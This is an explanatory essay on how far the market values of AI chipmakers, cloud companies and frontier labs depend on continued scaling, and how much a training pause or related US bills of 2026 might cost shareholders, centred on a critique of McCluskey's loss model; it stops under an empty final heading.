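# How far AI company valuations depend on continued scaling, and what a pause would do to them

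## Pauses, share prices and stranded assets explained

An AI pause is a binding halt or cap on training more capable AI models. It would restrict training, which builds a model, but not inference, which is running the finished model for users. People could therefore keep using every model that existed when the pause began. Campaigners and some legislators want a pause because they fear that more capable systems will be dangerous or impossible to control.

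A pause would also have a financial cost. Shares in AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies trade at prices that only much larger future profits could justify, and some of those profits may depend on better models than today's. Observers disagree about how much shareholders would lose. Some expect a pause to erase trillions of dollars. Others think the companies that own existing models and data centres would lose little, because customers would still want what those companies already sell. Still others think AI shares are overpriced and would fall with or without a pause. The size of the expected loss matters politically, because people who expect to lose a lot from a policy have reason to oppose it.

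### What a share price contains

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Investors value a future dollar at less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime and the future one might never arrive. The yearly return they demand for bearing a given risk is called the required return. At a required return of 9%, $100 of profit expected in ten years is worth about $42 now, and $100 expected in twenty years is worth about $18. The present value of a company's profits is the sum of all its expected future profits, each marked down in this way, and in theory the company's price should equal it. Actual prices also move with investors' mood and how easy it is to borrow, and nobody can observe investors' expectations directly.

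Market value is the share price times the number of shares or, for a private company, the value implied by its last funding round. A simple formula splits it in two:

no-growth value = yearly profit ÷ required return

growth value = market value − no-growth value

The first line gives the value of a company whose profit never changes and goes entirely to its owners. A company with a market value of $100 and a yearly profit of $3 earns 3% of its price. Investors who require 9% would pay only $33 for a permanent $3 a year, because $3 is 9% of $33. The other $67, two thirds of the price, is growth value, the part that present profits would not justify if they never changed.

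Growth value's share of the price depends heavily on the return investors require, which analysts have to estimate. If earnings are 3% of the share price, growth value is half the price when investors require a 6% return and three quarters when they require 12%.

If a company makes a loss, the formula counts its whole market value as growth value, because there is no profit to divide by the required return. This applies to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, cites its prospectus, which reported revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and a loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Counting all of Anthropic's value as growth value is correct by the definition but somewhat overstates the bet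 on growth, because part of an AI developer's spending goes on training its next model, and it would save that money if it stopped training.

A pause would not threaten all growth value, because some future revenue depends on wider use of existing models (adoption growth) rather than on better models (capability growth). The two are hard to tell apart in a company's accounts. For example, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT developer OpenAI, said business slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. That suggests capability growth, but Brockman also credited a workplace application and coding tools, which can win customers even when the underlying model stays the same.

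The prospect of a pause can move share prices even if no pause happens. Suppose a company would be worth $100 without a pause and $60 with one. If investors put the chance of a pause at 5%, they should pay $98 for it. If they raise that chance to 10%, they should pay $96, about 2% less. The conditional loss, meaning the fall in price if a pause does happen, is much larger, from $96 to $60, or more than a third. A small market reaction to political news therefore doesn't rule out a large conditional loss.

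### How money moves through the AI industry

Users pay frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable AI models. Deutscher, relaying a *Financial Times* report, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of September 2026, 77% higher than a year earlier. The labs pay cloud companies for the computing power used in training and inference. The largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and they buy most AI chips. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply) becomes revenue for Nvidia and other chipmakers.

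AI companies spend more on building than they earn, so they raise money from outside investors and lenders. Oracle, for instance, planned to raise $20 billion from new shares and debt to expand its AI infrastructure (dpa-AFX, *Oracle To Raise $20 Bln Through Stock And Bond Offerings*, 2026). The labs also raise money, and Anthropic took in roughly $81 billion from its share sale, which Stan describes as the largest first sale of shares on record.

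In practice, the roles in this chain overlap. Alphabet is a hyperscaler that also builds its own frontier models, and OpenAI has designed an inference chip with the chipmaker Broadcom. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft all took part in the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026, so some of OpenAI's suppliers have helped to fund their own customer.

The labs also make spending commitments well before the revenue arrives. OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres by July 2026, according to a report in *The Information* that Deutscher cites. That is about 13 times its annualised September revenue, although the payments are due over several years.

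Chipmakers' sales depend more on how fast computing capacity grows than on how much already exists. Suppose a cloud company with 100 racks of chips buys 70 more each year, 20 to replace old racks and 50 to expand. If it stops expanding but keeps all its customers, its own revenue holds steady, but it buys only 20 racks and the chipmaker's sales to it fall by 71%.

The table below gives market values for the main companies in the chain. Most come from a Bloomberg ranking reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026). An Associated Press count for the same day, published by ABC News in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), differs slightly, with Microsoft at $3.8 trillion. The Nvidia figure comes from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return*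 (2026).

| Company | Role | Market value | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | $3.99 trillion | 23 November | Sputnik |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | $3.7 trillion | 19 November | Kommersant |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler and frontier lab | $3.3 trillion | 19 November | Kommersant |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | $2.8 trillion | 19 November | Kommersant |
| Meta, Oracle | Hyperscalers | Each below $1.8 trillion (both ranked below Anthropic) | 19 November | Kommersant |
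| Anthropic | Frontier lab | About $1.75 trillion | 19 November | ABC News |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab, private | $1.25 trillion | 6 November | Deutscher |

Adding up the column would give a misleading total for "AI wealth". Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon earn a great deal from software, advertising and retail businesses that depend little on frontier models. Several of the companies listed also own parts of others, so the total would count some value twice.

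The figures also go out of date quickly. Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026), and $3.03 trillion on 20 November. On the next trading day it gained $954 billion, after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Hong (2026) calculated in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that about a quarter of the company's market value that Monday had been added since the announcement. The gain came from investors changing their minds about Nvidia's future, not from a matching increase in chip sales.

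### Stranded assets and three kinds of loss

A stranded asset is one that loses its value earlier than its owner expected because of a change in policy, technology or demand. For example, some power stations could no longer earn back their cost once governments opened the electricity market to competition. Climate analysts later applied the idea to coal, oil and gas. This led to the claim that there is a carbon bubble, meaning that investors overprice fossil-fuel companies whose reserves the world cannot burn in full if it is to meet its climate targets.

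Applied to AI, the term "stranded assets" can cover three losses. One is idle equipment. If a pause left a cluster of training chips idle, the money, labour and materials that went into it would be lost. The size of this loss depends on what else the equipment can do. A cluster that switches from training to inference is not stranded, or is only partly stranded if the new work pays less.

A pause could also cause losses through contracts that must still be paid. A lab may have agreed to rent computing power for years ahead, and a pause would not necessarily release it, so it could lose money even if it owns no idle machines. At first this loss is a transfer, because the cloud company receives what the lab pays for computing it no longer needs. If the lab cannot pay, the loss passes to the cloud company and perhaps to the bank or bondholders that financed the building.

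Share prices can fall simply because investors expect less profit in later years, even if no machine stands idle and no contract goes unpaid. The chipmaker in the example above has no stranded equipment, only missing orders, yet its shareholders could lose more than anyone. Their loss is real even though nothing physical disappears, because they can no longer sell their shares at the old price or borrow against that value.

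These losses overlap, so it is easy to exaggerate the total. Say a lab has agreed to pay a cloud company $10 billion over five years for a training cluster, and a pause makes the cluster useless to both. If the lab keeps paying, its shares should fall by roughly the present value of the payments, and the cloud company is no worse off until the contract ends. If the lab goes bankrupt, the cloud company is left with the cluster and its shares fall instead. Adding together the cost of the chips, the value of the contract and the drop in the share price would count much the same loss three times. The fall in the chipmaker's shares is an additional loss, because it reflects clusters that nobody will now order.

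### Forms of restraint and the US bills of 2026

In public debate, people often use "pause" for any proposal to slow or halt AI. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would stop, and therefore in which of these losses they would cause.

A training pause would restrict the models labs can build by setting a legal limit on either the computing power used in a training run or what the resulting model can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar included a pause on advanced AI development in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. The bill would also outlaw superintelligence, broadly AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

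Unlike a training pause, a ban on superintelligence would by itself leave labs free to improve their models until they reached the banned class, so the cost to investors would depend on how the law defined that class. The magazine *Reason* objected, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), that this bill's definition covers systems already in use. If that reading is right, the bill could threaten present revenue as well as growth. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

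Under a limit on the pace of capability growth, models would still improve, but more slowly. The limit would delay profits more than cancel them. At a required return of 9%, a three-year delay reduces the present value of a future profit by about 23%. The SAFE AI Act would let the federal government require such limits, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication *Transformer*, compares the act with two rival proposals. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

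The rival proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A lab could therefore pay for a training run and then be unable to sell the result, which is a different risk for investors from a pause in training. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised, is lighter than the other two in that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

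A data-centre moratorium would stop new construction, but labs could still train more capable models on the machines they have. Chipmakers and builders would be affected first. Owners of existing data centres might gain, because computing power would become scarcer and they could charge more for it. The federal proposals of 2026 included a bill for a national moratorium of this kind.

Finally, the labs could agree among themselves to slow down. This would require no new legislation, but any company could withdraw, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break competition law. Without a way to enforce it, the agreement would not be a pause in the sense used here, and investors would have reason to doubt that it would last.

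None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, as Stan notes, but a bill would still need President Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Investors therefore have to estimate how likely each bill is to become law, and share price movements on news of the bills are one of the few available clues to what a pause would cost.

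## The view that a pause would erase trillions of dollars

Some investors think AI share prices already include profits from models nobody has built yet. If they are right, a pause would strand AI wealth the way climate policy might strand oil reserves. The owners could avoid the loss only by preventing the pause or getting governments to weaken it, so they would have a strong reason to try.

Several investors made the financial part of this argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI leaders called for slower development. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) quotes James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management, who thought AI chip and infrastructure shares had "long priced in an uninterrupted capex [capital expenditure] boom". Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers to spend about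 $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, 36% more. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that chipmakers' shares had fallen more than hyperscalers' because chipmakers are most exposed if models improve more slowly.

Reuters also suggested that a forced pause would raise questions about what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth. Both were private at the time, and Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services predicted that shareholders would demand continued growth once the companies went public.

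The losses might extend beyond AI companies. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank ING that AI investment produced about a third of US economic growth in 2026. Ivan Feinseth, an analyst at Tigress Financial, told ABC News that the boom had also helped construction firms that build data centres and the manufacturers that supply them. He thought new rules could reduce those gains, but called regulation a concern rather than a catastrophe.

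### McCluskey's scenario

None of these investors put a number on the loss, but Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, did so in a model published in May 2026. McCluskey built the model to help protect personal investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

In McCluskey's scenario, job losses and serious accidents persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centres above a power threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Enforcement is imperfect, so capabilities still improve, but at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would.

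Spending on training falls by 90%. This leaves many chips idle, so computing power gets cheaper and customers use more of it for inference, which offsets some of the lost demand. Other high-performance computing slows by 15% because regulators cannot perfectly separate harmless research from the kind they want to stop. When the pause ends, training resumes under moderate regulation, and AI improves half as fast as it would have without regulation.

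McCluskey compares this with a future without a pause, in which economic growth gradually rises to 30% a year by 2040. Growth in rich countries has usually been between 1% and 3% a year in recent decades. The table shows McCluskey's projections of AI revenue in the two cases.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion |
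| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion |

In this scenario, AI revenue falls by only 2% in the first year of the pause. It grows by about a third in the second year, while the limits are still in force, and by 2040 it is 28 times its 2027 level. Shareholders still lose money because they bought at prices based on even higher revenue.

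To get from revenue to share prices, McCluskey assumes that investors adjust the price they will pay for each dollar of profit, mainly in response to expected growth and interest rates. A standard formula shows how this works for a company whose profit grows at a constant rate forever:

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If a company's investors require a return of 11% a year and expect its profit to grow 8% a year, its shares should cost about 33 times next year's profit. If a pause cuts expected growth to 2% and nothing else changes, they should cost 11 times profit, a fall of two thirds. But slower growth also tends to lower interest rates, which reduces the return investors require. If that return drops to 7%, the shares should cost 20 times profit, a fall of only 40%. McCluskey includes this effect, with interest rates in 2029 of roughly 11% without a pause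 and 7% with one.

### The estimated losses

Under McCluskey's median assumptions, a pause would immediately cut the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion. That is about five times the loss that *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports for companies on the Nasdaq exchange in one week of November 2026. Those companies lost over $4 trillion in the exchange's steepest weekly fall since 2020.

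| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22.0 trillion | $7.5 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3.0 trillion | $2.1 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35.0 trillion | $4.2 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
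| Total | $72.0 trillion | $20.0 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

More than a third of the loss disappears within a year. McCluskey expects markets to overreact at first, as nervous investors sell and lenders force people who bought shares with borrowed money to sell too. Companies outside AI recover almost completely. The remaining loss is $12.7 trillion, nearly all of it in the four AI groups.

### What drives the result

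McCluskey also published results with one assumption changed at a time. Each cell in the table below gives the immediate fall for the three settings in the order listed, with the median setting in the middle.

| Assumption | Settings | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 0.4, 0.7, 0.95 | 22.5%, 27.8%, 31.8% | 26.8%, 34.1%, 40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training runs | 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 | 22.2%, 27.8%, 31.2% | 26.3%, 34.1%, 38.9% |
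| Yearly growth in available computing power | 40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80% | 24.1%, 27.8%, 30.8% | 29.0%, 34.1%, 38.4% |
| Speed of AI progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75%, 50%, 30% | 24.5%, 27.8%, 30.3% | 29.5%, 34.1%, 37.7% |
| Length of the pause | 1, 2, 4 years | 27.5%, 27.8%, 29.6% | 33.7%, 34.1%, 36.7% |
| How many easy improvements remain | low, moderate, high | 27.1%, 27.8%, 28.4% | 33.2%, 34.1%, 34.9% |

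The two assumptions that most affect the estimated fall in the S&P 500 are how central AI is to growth and how much of AI's value depends on new training. McCluskey also varied them together, which gave the following falls.

| | Training share 0.25 | Training share 0.5 | Training share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI centrality 0.4 | 18.9% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| AI centrality 0.7 | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
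| AI centrality 0.95 | 24.6% | 31.8% | 35.9% |

The loss depends only modestly on the training share, which roughly separates capability growth from adoption growth. Halving the share from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the fall in the S&P 500 by only a fifth. Hyperscalers still lose 26% when three quarters of AI's near-term value comes from models that already exist.

The length of the pause matters even less. In McCluskey's results, extending the pause from one year to four raises the loss only from 27.5% to 29.6%. This is surprising if a pause lowers valuations mainly by delaying profits, because at a required return of 11%, a one-year delay reduces the present value of a future profit by 10% and a four-year delay reduces it by 34%.

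Much of the damage seems to come from slower growth after the pause. By 2029, AI revenue is half what it would have been. If revenue then grew at the same yearly rates as it would have without a pause, it would reach about $101 trillion in 2040. Under the regulation McCluskey expects, it reaches $26 trillion.

The $20 trillion estimate is for a pause followed by years of tighter regulation. In McCluskey's model, the S&P 500 falls by 24.5% even when AI progress recovers to 75% of its unregulated speed, and McCluskey gives no result for a return to full speed. The published results therefore do not show how much a temporary pause would cost if investors were confident that all restrictions would end with it.

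### Problems with the estimate

The most important assumption is that share prices will already reflect explosive growth when the pause begins. Bond prices in late 2026 showed little sign that investors expected such growth. Croucher puts the yield on ten-year US government bonds at close to 5% in November. Investors who expected interest rates to reach 11% in 2029 and stay there would have wanted between 9% and 10% a year to lend for ten years. Even the 7% that McCluskey expects with a pause is higher than the November yield.

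McCluskey's model assumes that AI's power will surprise both markets and voters, mainly in 2027, and that prices will rise before governments act. McCluskey does not claim that prices in May 2026 already included this growth. Much of the wealth that the pause would destroy therefore did not yet exist when McCluskey wrote. The five hyperscalers are worth $22 trillion at the start of the modelled pause, but they were worth less than $13.4 trillion on 19 November 2026. A 34% fall from that level would erase less than $4.6 trillion, compared with $7.5 trillion in the model. If McCluskey is right about 2027, an earlier pause would cost shareholders less and give them less reason to fight it.

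Even the higher prices in the model seem too low for the growth it describes. Suppose AI companies keep 20% of their revenue as profit and investors require a 15% annual return. Without a pause, the profits from 2036 to 2040 alone would be worth about $26 trillion in 2028. McCluskey values the four AI groups at $37 trillion before the pause, which would leave $11 trillion for all their other profits, including those after 2040 and the hyperscalers' income from software, advertising and retail. Investors in the model must therefore doubt that the explosive growth will happen, or expect AI companies to keep little of the revenue as profit.

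McCluskey's summary gives an "implied" loss of $839.5 trillion in the AI sector's market value, which is plainly wrong because it is more than 20 times what the four AI groups are worth before the pause. The figure is 7.5 times the summary's present value of lost AI revenue, $111.9 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the program multiplied the lost revenue by 7.5 as if it were a single year's sales. Investors often value a company at several times its yearly sales, but the $111.9 trillion already covers many years of revenue. The error does not seem to affect the main result, because the losses of the five groups add up to $20 trillion without it.

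McCluskey also counts the frontier labs in the S&P 500 total, although Anthropic and OpenAI were private in May 2026. Without them the loss is $18 trillion, or 26%. Some double counting may remain because hyperscalers and chipmakers own stakes in the labs. But the labs account for only about a tenth of the total loss, so neither problem changes the estimate much.

The estimate for hyperscalers looks weaker. McCluskey predicted in May that debate about a pause might move AI shares within a year, and it seems to have done so within four months. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an index of chipmakers fell by almost 6% on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown. If a pause would cut chipmakers' share prices by 56%, that fall implies that investors raised their estimate of the chance of a pause by about 11 percentage points.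 If the estimate for hyperscalers were right, their shares should then have fallen by 3% to 4%. Instead, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each rose by 1% to 2%, and Amazon fell by 1.6%.

One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as oil prices and bond yields were rising too. Investors were also reacting to talk of a slowdown, which would be much milder than an international pause followed by years of regulation. Still, judging by the prices, investors thought chipmakers and hyperscalers faced different risks, whereas McCluskey expects both to lose heavily.

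A Chinese valuation model implies a smaller loss from delay. 华尔街见闻's *从故事到估值* ("From story to valuation") treats the hyperscalers' AI businesses and the main model developers as a single company that investors value at $5.5 trillion. This company builds its data centres, then keeps replacing worn-out chips while it waits for demand to take off. Each extra year of waiting reduces its value by $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion, so a two-year delay would cost roughly $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, or 11% to 29% of the total. In McCluskey's model, hyperscalers and labs together lose $9.6 trillion, or 38%.

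McCluskey's model includes the hyperscalers' whole market value, at the higher prices expected in 2027, while the Chinese model covers only their AI businesses. The Chinese model describes demand that arrives late for any reason, and it does not include a pause in training. It also assumes that the AI industry eventually reaches the same size despite the delay. If AI's eventual revenue were instead smaller by 1% of world economic output, the loss would be between $0.9 trillion and $4.0 trillion. In this model too, permanently shrinking the industry can cost far more than delaying it by a year.

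### Replies to McCluskey

Some readers thought the estimate was too optimistic about existing AI. McCluskey argued that economic growth would rise above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because companies would keep adapting it to uses such as robotics. One reader found this very hard to believe. McCluskey replied that current AI is already intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining engineering problems are expensive but ordinary. If the sceptical reader is right, AI revenue would grow more slowly during and after a pause, and a pause might cost shareholders even more than McCluskey estimates. But there would then also be reason to doubt that robotics would boom without a pause.

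Another reader argued that only the mass replacement of human workers could justify the prices of AI companies. This is a stronger version of the view that a pause would destroy AI wealth, because it implies that wider use of present models would never be enough. The reader added that replacing so many people would cause a political crisis. If so, public anger would be a serious risk to investors even without a pause, and part of the wealth in McCluskey's no-pause case might never appear.

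A third objection was that McCluskey seemed to confuse the stock market with the economy. Money that leaves AI shares can go into other shares, and over a longer period workers and materials can also move to other industries. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, likewise argues that the resources now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. The objection is strongest against the 12% fall in companies outside AI, but in McCluskey's own figures that loss is almost gone after a year. Moving builders from data centres to housing would do little for people who bought Nvidia shares before the pause, who would still have lost money.

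Yglesias also notes that people worried about AI risk have mostly given optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, because they expect AI to transform the economy. McCluskey's estimate fits this pattern, since the more powerful someone expects AI to become, the more wealth they will expect a pause to destroy.

### How much opposition McCluskey expects

The model predicts only "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and McCluskey does not conclude that shareholders could block one. McCluskey expects voters who fear for their jobs to push for a strong pause. National security officials would also have influence, in a direction McCluskey finds hard to predict.

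The prediction also assumes that, by the time the $20 trillion disappears, governments have decided that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and have agreed on an international agency to control it. Shareholders who wanted to prevent the pause have already failed and can only try to loosen or shorten it. The model is much less informative about how hard they would fight beforehand, when most voters and governments might still be undecided.

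McCluskey also stood to lose from a pause. Shares in the memory-chip maker Micron made up about a third of McCluskey's wealth, and McCluskey had begun selling AI shares at a rate of 1% to 2% a week. When a reader asked about supporting a pause, McCluskey said the time was not yet right, but expected to support one by the time it became politically possible.

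## The view that owners of existing models and data centres would lose little

McCluskey expects a pause to cut the hyperscalers' market value by about a third. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks slower AI progress would mainly hurt the companies that sell chips and other data-centre equipment. The cloud companies that buy the equipment could end up with more cash than before. If Luria is right, an AI pause would differ from a limit on burning oil, because the owners of existing models and data centres could keep using most of what they own.

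### Luria's argument

Luria explained this to Roytburg on 14 September 2026, as chipmakers' shares fell and most hyperscalers' rose. If AI keeps improving exponentially, he said, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the returns on their existing data centres. He predicted that all of them would stop building and "just digest what they have".

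He compared this with Amazon after the Covid-19 pandemic. Amazon had added warehouses quickly while people shopped from home, then found it had too many. Martineau reported in *Amazon Quietly Axed Millions of Square Feet of Warehouse Space* that the company cancelled plans for nearly 10 million square feet in three months, including more than a dozen fulfilment centres and delivery facilities. Amazon kept using the warehouses it had built, so sales continued while construction spending fell, and its cash flow surged.

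The comparison has limits. Amazon cut back because it had spare space, whereas cloud companies in 2026 have struggled to meet demand for computing power. Warehouses also age slowly, since shoppers don't care whether a parcel comes from a new building, but an AI chip has to compete with better chips within a year or two. Amazon's experience supports Luria's point that cash flow can jump when building stops, but it is a poor guide to how long the extra cash would last.

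### More cash, less growth

Operating cash flow is the cash a company collects from its customers minus its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains of that after capital expenditure, and the company can use it to pay shareholders or repay debt. The table shows a hypothetical cloud company that buys only replacement equipment once a pause begins.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 150 | 150 |
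| Capital expenditure | 120 | 40 |
| Free cash flow | 30 | 110 |

The company gains 80 in free cash flow, and its suppliers lose the same amount in sales. Even if some customers left, its operating cash flow would have to fall from 150 to below 70 before it had less free cash than during the boom.

Real hyperscalers are spending even more heavily. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a forecast from Arete Research, a London firm that analyses technology shares, that capital spending will take nearly all of the cash their operations generate this year. In July, Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, that the hyperscalers were starting to show returns on their AI investments, but that the cost of building was reducing their free cash flow.

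Some investors were acting on similar reasoning in July, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown. Masoni (2026), in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, described a bet that spending growth would soon slow. UBS expected the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure to rise 76% to $673 billion in 2026, then 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028, according to 中财网's *AI支出增速放缓 投资者转向云服务巨头* (2026) ("AI spending growth slows, investors turn to cloud giants"). Several funds had sold chip shares and bought hyperscalers, and one fund manager said an end to the acceleration would be good for cloud companies and bad for chipmakers. A Wall Street veteran quoted by Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, argued that limits on spending could make the AI boom last longer.

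But extra cash does not guarantee a higher share price. At a required return of 9%, investors would pay about 1,220 for a company that produced free cash flow of 110 a year forever. Shareholders in the invented company would gain if it was worth 1,000 before the pause. If it was worth 2,000, because they had expected new data centres to bring in far more, they would lose 39% even though free cash flow had nearly quadrupled. If free cash flow could still grow by 3% a year as more customers took up existing models, the company would be worth about 1,830 and the loss would be only 8%. Hyperscalers would therefore need some adoption growth, as well as lower spending, to lose little.

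They would also need to stop building at the same time, because a company that stopped alone could lose customers to those that kept expanding. Luria called slowing down an all-or-nothing game, and doubted that the slowdown under discussion in September was real because no lab had announced a halt to training. A binding pause would make it easier for all of them to cut spending at once. That could help cloud companies that are building more than they would like because they fear falling behind.

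### How much computing a pause would free

How much a pause would cost data-centre owners depends partly on how much of their equipment is used for training. Published estimates vary and measure different things. Yicai's *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (2026) ("Where is China's opportunity in computing in the age of inference?") gives a worldwide estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. IT之家's *Gartner预估2026年AI推理支出首次超越模型训练* (2026) ("Gartner expects AI inference spending to overtake training for the first time in 2026") covers rented cloud infrastructure. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, relays a claim by Positron AI, which sells inference servers and so has an interest in a high figure for inference. For OpenAI, the best source is *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power.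 Epoch AI also used press reports to estimate Anthropic's spending.

| Estimate | What it covers | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, in Yicai | AI data-centre capacity worldwide | 47% in 2025, about 60% in 2030 |
| Gartner, in IT之家 | Spending on rented cloud infrastructure built for AI | 55% in 2026, 59% in 2027 |
| Positron AI, in Knight | AI workloads | About two thirds in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's computing | About half in 2025, less in 2024 |
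| Epoch AI | Anthropic's spending on computing | About 40% in 2025 |

Gartner's figure deserves little weight here because it must leave out most of what the frontier labs spend on computing. It covers a market of $42 billion in 2026, less than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing that year.

The figures for OpenAI may understate inference. Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers, and it is debatable whether that capacity should count as the labs' own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Including it would raise inference from about half of OpenAI's compute to about 60%.

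A pause on more capable models would affect much less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing power, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, together used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. If half of their share went on research and training, as at OpenAI, then frontier research and training used less than a quarter of the total. Much of the rest is used for work that a training pause would not affect. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

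The pause might not even free the whole quarter. Epoch AI found that labs spend only a small share of their research and development computing budget on final training runs, which produce the finished model. Most of it goes on experiments. A law that banned only large final runs would leave experiments legal, although labs would have less reason to run them.

A later pause could affect a larger share of the world's AI computing power, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase theirs a third faster than everyone else. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

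### Whether training chips can do other work

Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so the whole cluster needs an expensive high-speed network. For inference, an operator runs many copies of the finished model, each on a small group of chips serving its own users. A training cluster can also run inference, but its owner will have paid for more network than inference needs.

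The chips' calculating speed would also be partly wasted. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token a chip must read the entire model from memory. According to Yicai, an Nvidia H100 chip running a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 21 milliseconds to read the model and about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Operators can recover much of the lost speed by producing a token for dozens of users each time the chip reads the model, though some users then wait longer.

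Companies choose sites for frontier training mainly for power and land, and these sites are often far from users. The distance matters little for work that isn't urgent, such as processing large batches of documents, though live conversation works best from a nearby site.

Two examples from 2026 suggest that owners can find new uses for their machines. xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic. The deal, which also covers part of a second site, is worth up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic has also written software that moves work between four families of chips at different cloud providers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But xAI's tenant was another frontier lab trying to expand quickly, and such tenants would be harder to find after a pause.

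### Demand for the freed chips

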